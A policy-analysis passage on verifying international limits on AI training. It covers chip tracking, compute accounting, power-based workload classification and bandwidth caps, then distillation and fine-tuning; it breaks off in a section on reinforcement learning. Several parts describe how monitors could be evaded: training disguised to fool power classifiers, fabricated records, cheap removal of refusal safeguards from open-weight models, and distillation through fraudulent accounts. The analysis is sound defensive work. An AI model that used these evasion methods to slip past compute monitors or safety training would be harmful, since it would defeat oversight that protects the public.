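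### Counting the chips

For this reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that high-bandwidth memory. The chemical industry has no supply chain this narrow. States could register each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. As a last resort, they could halt production.

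Koopmanschap and Barten judge this technically sufficient for new chips, but they leave out commercial and legal objections. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Of the 20.2 million in their total, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

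A million chips is more than 30 times what the 10²⁶ FLOP run needs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI computing. Even the low estimate would be enough chips for ten 10²⁶ FLOP runs at once. Sales records can therefore rule out a secret rival to Colossus 2 with some confidence, but not a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

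Inspectors who can enter the buildings do much better. Scher and Thiergart describe teams that count chips, check each one's unique identifier, install cameras and watch the gates for anything going in or out. The START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union included similar gate monitoring. Scher and Thiergart rate these measures as highly feasible within a year or two. Servers at known places could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This would take two to four years to prepare and would fail if someone extracted the secret key used to identify the chip.

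Frontier training is easier to see and inspect because a few companies own most AI computing. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. But knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to identify who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so an agreement would have to require cloud companies to keep records of their customers' work.

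### Accounting for chip-hours

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to learn what the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits this into two checks. Inspectors confirm that the declared jobs really ran as declared, and that those jobs account for nearly everything the chips did. The second check is compute accounting. It works by subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − confirmed chip-hours

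A site passes if the unexplained hours are too few for a banned run. Power meters can independently check the totals. If the chips draw more power than their declared work should need, or the declared work runs suspiciously slowly, something else may be running.

The difficulty depends on how large the banned run is compared with the site's computing capacity. The 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 70 million chip-hours. Colossus 2 has some 3.5 billion H100-equivalent hours over the same 100 days, so inspectors would have to confirm 98% of the site's work before the remainder was too small for the banned run. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would have to confirm about 80%. At a site with 58,000 H100s, confirming half would be enough for the 10²⁶ limit.

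Inspectors can check a declared training job by re-running parts of it. The operator saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code and data used between them. An inspector picks an interval at random, loads the earlier copy into a data centre that both sides trust, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the later copy. If the two match closely, the training in that interval probably happened as declared. Inspectors can also re-run inference by feeding the same inputs to the same model.

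Inspectors can keep the cost down by re-running only a sample of entries. Suppose that an operator hides the 10²⁶ run at Colossus 2 behind false entries covering 2% of the site's chip-hours, and that re-running always exposes a false entry. If inspectors draw entries in proportion to their chip-hours, the chance that k draws include at least one false entry is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. This reaches 95% at about 150 draws, a modest number for a site worth tens of billions of dollars.

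The weak point is the assumption that re-running always exposes a false entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a cheat may be able to fabricate records that pass the test without doing the work, so inspectors need further checks on the code and data. Scher and Thiergart also see a political obstacle, because re-running requires access to code and weights, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

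Newer designs try to avoid a shared machine. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes that each side use its own trusted computers to repeat the same work, then compare the answers. Devices attached to the network record the traffic between chips. The operator keeps the records and gives the inspectors only signed hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The inspectors can then demand a random sample, which is checked in a secure environment that reveals only its findings, in an agreed format. Cankaya intends the system for existing data centres, but wrote the working paper mainly to find out whether other researchers agree with the design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also uses a cluster's traffic as evidence that no undeclared work ran, but leaves others to judge whether the declared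 work was allowed.

A related idea is to control what data leaves the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that all traffic pass through the inspectors' equipment and that the operator show that permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs. The better the prediction, the less data from undeclared work the operator could smuggle out. If only 10 kilobytes a second remained unexplained, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take about three years. But the same rate could carry well over a thousand words of text a second, so this protects better against moving a secret model than against using it on site.

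None of these methods is ready for a treaty. In 2025 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found plausible answers to every technical problem it identified, but also that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been tested against a serious opponent. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need far less preparation, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

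### Reading the power supply

Workload classification is less intrusive because it tries to identify the type of work from outside. Inference runs data through a model in one direction. Training adds a second pass in the opposite direction, which needs about twice as much computation as the first, and then updates the weights. Classification relies on how these extra stages change a chip's power draw.

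Several studies in 2026 tested whether sensor or power readings can reveal what AI chips are doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from sensors built into nine types of Nvidia chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on an H200, then flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre.

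| Test | Training without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: built-in sensors | 98.2% accuracy in telling training from other work | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: probe on one chip | 97% accuracy across training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson: comparison with recorded permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
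| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated facility meter | At least 96% detected within five minutes | 27% detected within five minutes, 87% within a day |

The facility meter can detect training because chips training one model work in sync. About once a second, they switch from computing at high power to exchanging results at lower power, so the site's electricity use rises and falls regularly. A meter that takes two readings a second can pick up this pattern, which inference for many customers doesn't produce.

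These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought a state might disguise training as inference by running it 20% slower. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The one approach that defeated the simulated facility meter needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model in small trials. The same increase would raise the number of chips needed for the 10²⁶ run from 29,000 to between 56,000 and 106,000. Those chips would be a serious burden for a cheat with a separate hidden site, but they would be only 4% to 7% of the chips at Colossus 2.

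Inspectors also have to trust the readings. The operator's own software reads the built-in sensors and could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on hardware that prevents tampering. An external probe avoids this problem but requires access to the machines. In Kimpson's method, inspectors make the reference recordings on the operator's chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training.

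All the experiments are also far smaller than a frontier run. Kimpson used one chip and a model of 168 million weights, and the facility study had no measurements from a real data centre. False alarms matter more at scale. In ordinary conditions, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At a site with 100,000 chips doing other work, that could mean 3,000 false flags at a time. Inspectors can demand stronger evidence before acting, but they will then miss more training.

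A perfect classifier could reveal training at a site declared as inference only. But if a company openly trains many smaller models there, even that classifier would detect nothing unusual, and inspectors would have to go back to the accounts to find out whether some of that work belongs to one large run.

### Limiting bandwidth between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting communication between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each chip calculates for the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside.

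A pod of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to complete the 10²⁶-operation run alone. To share the run, pods would have to send gradients to one another. For a model with 405 billion weights, like Meta's Llama 3.1, a full set of 16-bit gradients is 810 gigabytes. Over a link of 100 megabits a second, each exchange would take 18 hours, and a run needs many thousands of exchanges. Text takes far less data, so the pod could still answer customers' questions over the same link.

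Limiting connection speeds is probably the closest to use of the methods for controlling what known chips do. Scher and Thiergart think that states could set it up with small changes to existing equipment, and check it through inspections and cameras without seeing any code. The limit would hamper services that handle images and video, and training methods that exchange less data would make it less effective. It also suits only sites whose owners have agreed to do no large training, because a declared frontier run needs the fast connections that the limit removes. States would need other methods to check that run.

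### Visible but hard to distinguish

The main objection to premise 2 is that a training cluster is easy to see but hard to distinguish from a cluster doing something else. For example, Epoch AI can follow the construction of Colossus 2 by satellite and estimate its computing power. But SpaceXAI, which owns the chips, uses them alongside Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Observers can't tell from the chillers and gas turbines which of these companies is training a model, which is serving the public, or whether an army is using the results. The same cluster can serve all these purposes, as Daley argued in placing AI between missiles and biotechnology.

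The objection matters more for some rules than for others. Training a model for a hospital and training one for a weapons laboratory can involve identical computations, so inspectors could not use power meters to enforce a ban on military training. A rule about the amount of training avoids this problem because it covers both models equally, and inspectors can verify it without judging a model's purpose.

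Mixed use still makes verification harder, because the operator has to explain nearly all of a site's other work to show that it did no banned training. This includes work unrelated to the agreement. An intelligence agency renting 5% of a large site would have to open its records or leave a gap in the accounts big enough to hide the 10²⁶ run. Bandwidth limits could close some of these gaps without exposing the agency's secret work, but only if the agency did not need to train large models of its own.

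### Daley's feedback loop

The trade-off between transparency and security that arms control scholars describe therefore applies to data centres too. Daley argues that in AI this trade-off is self-reinforcing. Monitoring data reveals more than compliance. A series of simple reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and information about hiring and publications, such data may reveal when the next model is due. Governments must also consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from data stored today.

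An inspected state that fears exposing its secrets shares less data, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to this uncertainty and demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of exposure. Better analytical tools don't necessarily help, because they reveal more secrets as well as more violations. On this account, technically stronger monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

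Daley illustrates the politics with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, and neither was derived by seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which needed inspection most.

Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from AI hardware to recover the design and weights of models and even the text of users' conversations. A sensor that helps inspectors identify training might therefore also help a spy steal the model being trained.

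Daley proposes "filterability", in which monitoring should use technical design and institutional rules to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, so that the inspected state does not have to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. That state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other sources. Daley expects this to slow the loop without breaking it, and says that whether filterability can work against a hostile state is conjecture.

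The 2026 experiments suggest that inspectors could use sensors too slow to capture the details a spy wants most. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled current ten million times a second, but their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256. The simulated facility meter needed only two readings a second. But slow readings would still show when a company trained and roughly how long each step took, so Daley's worry about revealing a laboratory's schedule would remain.

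### How close this is to a chemical plant

In some respects a frontier data centre is easier to inspect than a chemical plant. A handful of factories make its most important components, and a few companies own most of those components. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of any kind above 10 MW, while the OPCW has to cover thousands of chemical plants. With fewer sites to cover, inspectors could stay permanently at the largest ones instead of visiting for a day every few years. FLOP, the quantity in the agreement, is also at least as easy to specify as tonnes of a chemical.

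On-site inspection would be weaker for AI training than for chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors can limit their instruments to a library of known compounds, which filters out unrelated information, and a match with a nerve agent is strong evidence of a violation. By contrast, finding training proves very little, because most training would be lawful. Inspectors would have to measure how much of it belongs to a single run, which requires nearly complete records. Those records would be harder to filter than the results of a chemical test.

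AI companies also have more to lose from inspection than chemical firms do, because they are still making valuable discoveries, much as biotechnology companies were in the 1990s. Chemical inspectors can work from yearly declarations, but a site like Colossus 2 might finish a 10²⁶ run in two days. Daley points out that if inspectors detect a run only after its owners have trained and copied the model, they learn what happened but get no warning. An agreement would therefore need continuous monitoring and a way to intervene within hours.

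Premise 2 is therefore right about size and concentration, at least for the largest runs. But frontier training is distinctive only if the rule limits the amount of training, inspectors have instruments inside the site, and those instruments work as well on a hundred thousand chips as they have on one.

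## Fine-tuning and distillation: how small they are and what they can change

A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips, so inspectors at least have a building to visit and a large block of chip-hours to account for. Changing a finished model takes far less compute. Premise 3 of the two-phase argument is that this downstream work is small, widespread and generic, which is true of most fine-tuning and distillation. Premise 4, that dangerous capability cannot come from downstream work alone, is harder to defend.

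### Three ways to change a model

Full fine-tuning repeats the basic step of pretraining on new data. Take an example made up of a question x and a desired answer y. The model calculates a probability for each token of the answer (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. A formula called the loss measures how improbable the model found the right answer:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

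The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect L, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. After many steps, the model's answers come to resemble the examples.

The amount of computation depends on the number of weights n and the number of tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × n × D

Running the data forward through the model takes two of the six FLOP, and the backward pass that produces the corrections takes four. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, n counts only the active weights.

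The number of chips needed for fine-tuning often depends more on memory than on speed. With the usual methods, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer stores the corrections and their running averages as well as the weights. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, which just fits on eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Llama 3.1 405B would need more than 80 H100s.

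Low-rank fine-tuning, usually known as LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. To a matrix M with d rows and k columns, the method adds the product of two thin ones:

M′ = M + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 16. If r is 16 and d and k are both 8,192, the original matrix holds 67 million numbers and the add-on holds 262,144, or 0.4% as many. The method works when the new task needs only a fairly simple change to each matrix, and is less suitable for teaching a model a lot of new material.

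LoRA saves only about a third of the computation, because the data still has to pass through the whole model in both directions. It mainly saves memory. The frozen weights of the 32-billion-weight model take up 64 gigabytes, so a modest job can run on a single H100. The add-on is a separate file of about 250 megabytes that anyone with the original model can load.

Distillation is fine-tuning in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. In the older and stricter form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" is a loose name for training on a teacher's text, but this is now the common meaning, and it requires no access to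 the teacher's weights. The teacher can also score the student's attempts, and the developer can use those scores for reinforcement learning.

In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer explained that distillation is attractive because an expensive model has to answer a hard question only once, and a team can then use the answer in training repeatedly.

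### Two jobs on the chip formula

Consider a small job of 10²¹ FLOP and a larger one of 10²³ FLOP. Using the same H100s at 40% of peak speed as before, eight chips would finish the small job in

t = 10²¹ / (8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 312,500 seconds

or 3.6 days. Sixteen chips would finish the larger one in about 15.6 million seconds, or six months.

Eight H100s fit in one standard server, which draws about 11 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, roughly what an electric car takes from a fast home charger. Satellites can reliably detect data centres only from around a thousand times that power. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the small job costs about $1,400 and the larger one about $140,000.

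For a model with 32 billion weights, 10²¹ FLOP is enough for one training pass over about 5 billion tokens, and 10²³ FLOP for about 520 billion.

The accounting methods that work for frontier runs fail at this size. Catching a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP at Colossus 2 would take about 150 random checks, but catching the 10²³ job would take about 150,000 and the 10²¹ job about 15 million. Neither job needs a site like Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten's total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips would make up about 2.5 million groups of eight.

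Both jobs can be set against the features that separated inspected chemistry from uninspected biology.

| Feature | Job of 10²¹ FLOP | Job of 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum scale | Biology-like: one server | Biology-like: two servers for six months, or about 290 chips for ten days |
| Regrowth | Biology-like: anyone with the base model and the data can repeat it within days | Biology-like: repeating the job takes longer, but one saved copy of the result makes that unnecessary |
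| Definition | Biology-like: a threshold this low would cover a great deal of routine work | Mixed: a threshold is usable, though it would still cover many harmless models |
| Test on site | Biology-like: a sensor can detect training, but inspectors must study the data or the model to learn its purpose | Biology-like, for the same reason |
| Secrets | Biology-like: the training examples may be a company's private records | Biology-like, for the same reason |
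| Lawful users | Biology-like: companies, universities and hobbyists | Mixed: fewer organisations, some of them already answering to regulators |

The larger job is slightly easier to regulate because fewer jobs are that large. The EU already treats 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings documentation duties. But neither job has the large scale or the rare lawful use that chemical inspectors use to decide where to look.

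### What developers have made at this scale

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, along with several smaller models distilled from it. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil it. One pass over that many tokens with a 32-billion-weight student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

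This is slightly less than the small job above, and about one five-thousandth of what R1 took. Producing the tokens takes even less compute, about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and each of those weights takes two FLOP.

Much smaller jobs have produced useful models. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere made s1, another reasoning model from early 2025, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. That excludes failed attempts and choosing the examples, which probably took more chip-hours.

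Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In late 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. If each example ran to 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about two hours on an eight-chip server. By February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan were using GPT-4o's plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. Lawful users like Meituan make distillation hard to supervise.

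Larger efforts still fall between the two sample jobs in compute. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Training a student model with 32 billion active weights once on all those tokens would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in five weeks.

### Distillation through public interfaces

Claude's weights are secret, so anyone who wants to distil it has to send questions to Anthropic's service or a company that resells access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek used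 some of its questions to have Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and others to have it write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

The largest reported campaign came later. In a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. OpenAI made a similar complaint in February, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026).

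These are accusations by companies against their competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), the Washington think tank SCSP adds up the reports to at least 44.8 million exchanges, but cautions that the counts come from the provider alone. It notes that distillation is a standard technique, and objects to the deception used to get access. Anthropic also says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

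Such campaigns are hard to spot from a single account. In Alibaba's case, 28.8 million exchanges spread over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

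Large-scale distillation of a closed model is an exception to the idea that downstream work leaves nothing to inspect, because it leaves a record with the teacher's owner even if the student's training is invisible. An agreement could require companies to check their records for signs of distillation and share what they find. But these records show only that somebody collected answers. Distilling an open-weight model leaves no such record, because the distiller can run the model privately.

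### How far open models trail

Anyone planning to modify a model without its owner's knowledge has to start from an open-weight one. The gap between open and closed models therefore determines how soon others can build on an ability that appears in a closed model.

On general tests, open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. In May, Epoch AI (2026) put the average gap since January at four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured each model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The true lag could be longer, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

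Tests of cyberattack skills mostly show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) put that model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind across all its tests, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

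The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not, so the private figure is probably a better guide to abilities that have no public test.

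Even eight months is short compared with the time states take to negotiate an agreement, and open models are already capable enough to matter. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### What downstream work can add

Whether modification "creates" a capability depends on whether the ability must be new to the world or only new to a particular model and the people who hold it. Premise 4 is much stronger by the first standard than by the second.

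Most of the evidence that modification only draws out existing abilities comes from how little data it needs. The thousand worked answers used to fine-tune s1 cannot contain all the mathematics it uses, so it must have learned most of that mathematics in pretraining. Fine-tuning taught it to apply that knowledge in long chains of reasoning.

Epoch AI's comparison of DeepSeek's student models is further evidence. The students were all trained on the same examples, but their scores depended heavily on the size of the model each was built on. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

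| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-weight student scores close to its teacher, while the smallest scores less than half as high as the teacher on two of the three tests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

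The same students are also evidence that distillation adds some capability. Epoch AI found that models reaching similar scores through pretraining needed several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. The MATH figure may overstate the benefit of distillation, since most of the students score above 90% and the test barely distinguishes between them. Across a broad set of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several, probably less than ten.

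Yue, Chen and colleagues reached a similar view with a different method in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than versions trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training had mainly made existing solutions more likely. Distilled models solved problems that their originals did not, so in these tests distillation gave them ways of reasoning from the teacher model that they had lacked.

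The difference between broad and narrow abilities matters for an arms control agreement because someone who wants help with one kind of weapon does not need a model that is good at nearly everything. A laboratory that wants to compete with OpenAI does, and distillation gets it only part of the way. If the dangerous skill is like competition mathematics, where worked examples can demonstrate the method, a cheap student model might learn most of it. If the skill depends on wide scientific knowledge, as GPQA does, small students will fall well short. Nobody can tell from these benchmarks which case applies to a given weapon.

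Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggest that hard practical skills transfer less well than general scores imply. SCSP puts it at 158 on Epoch AI's index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible because a student model can pick up its teacher's style on common tasks without the skill needed for rare ones. However, Kimi K3 differs from its rivals in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish whether distillation is the cause.

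People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI as a whole. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap with American AI was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

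A student may also lack its teacher's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can train these safeguards out of an open-weight model at little cost, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. If an inspector approves a model because it refuses to help with weapons, that approval therefore covers only the version inspected.

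The weak reading of premise 4 still holds. Small downstream jobs depend on abilities that somebody's frontier training created, and there is little sign that they push far beyond the best available teacher. This does not extend to frontier-scale post-training. The strong reading, that a model acceptable at the end of training stays acceptable however people modify it, is false. So an agreement that prevents anyone from training a dangerous model also limits what others can make downstream. An agreement that allows such training subject to inspection limits them much less, because the ability can spread afterwards through copied weights or copied answers.

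### The teacher problem

Distillation also undermines compute thresholds, which use a model's own training compute as a guide to what it can do. Suppose a rule applies above 10²⁵ FLOP. One company trains a teacher with 10²⁶ FLOP and complies. Another pretrains a student with 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses 2 × 10²² FLOP to train it on the teacher's answers. The student's total is about a third of the threshold, so the rule doesn't apply to it, even though some of its ability comes from the teacher's training run.

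Open models are already in this range. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better training methods may explain much of the difference in compute. By these estimates, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

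Regulators could try to count the teacher's contribution toward the student's training compute. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would barely change the total, since in the R1 case that was only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Adding the teacher's entire training compute would be too strict, because it would put every student of a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher over the threshold, including models as weak as the smallest in the table. It might also cover developers who never meant to distil anything, because internet text now contains a lot of AI output. Regulators could instead test what the student can do, but inspectors would then need access to the model as well as compute measurements.

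Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, warned that governance built around large computing clusters would overlook small, cheaply trained models. Governments have not closed this gap since. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures reported by the developers themselves. None had an independent way to check whether anyone had used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

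### Europe's one-third rule

Under EU guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only in exceptional cases. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

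For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, the line is at about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing it within 90 days would take around 4,100 H100s at 40% utilisation. The larger of the two sample jobs uses less than 1% of the compute needed to reach the line, and the smaller uses less than 0.01%.

This threshold is a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but it would be a poor one for an arms control agreement because the allowance grows with the original model's training compute. A firm that modifies a model trained with 10²³ FLOP becomes a provider after using about 3 × 10²² FLOP. A firm that modifies Llama can use nearly 400 times as much before becoming one, even though Llama is the more capable starting point. One proposed treaty includes a fixed cap on post-training, which would at least avoid this flaw.

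The rule does not solve the teacher problem either. It compares the new training with the model whose weights the developer changed, and a distilled student usually starts from a different model than its teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student started from a Qwen model that took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. Distillation added about 0.02% to that, a figure that does not depend on how much compute went into the teacher, R1.

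Even a modification large enough to cross the one-third line would not be reliably visible from outside. For Llama, crossing it would take 4,100 chips, which would draw about 6 MW including cooling and other equipment. Satellites do not reliably find data centres that small.

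## Large post-training runs and mass deployment

According to Premise 3, work on a model after frontier training is small, widespread and generic. This is true of fine-tuning on a single server, but some work on finished models uses whole data centres. Part of frontier training also looks much like running an ordinary service for customers.

### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning on a language model is a loop. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at a problem such as fixing a bug in a program. A checker, often another program, scores the rollouts. A trainer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and sends the new weights to the machines that generate the next rollouts. Generating rollouts is inference, and only the trainer's step changes the model.

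Generating rollouts takes most of the time. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured this while building Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the reasoning version with 32 billion weights, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as training on them. Generation used 87% of the energy in that version's own post-training. The trainer's chips spent about three quarters of the time idle, waiting for rollouts. Other developers plan for the same imbalance. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster divided into a small group of training machines and a larger group that generates rollouts.

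Generating rollouts takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. A model generates one token at a time, and for each one, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, the chips have to read the model's weights and the stored context from memory, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active weight, while learning from it takes about six, so inference accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic if the trainer uses every rollout.

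Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, completing 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining in 90 days takes about 5,100 H100s, while the same amount of reinforcement learning takes about 10,300. A threshold in FLOP therefore understates how much of a site reinforcement learning occupies.

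### How large its share has become

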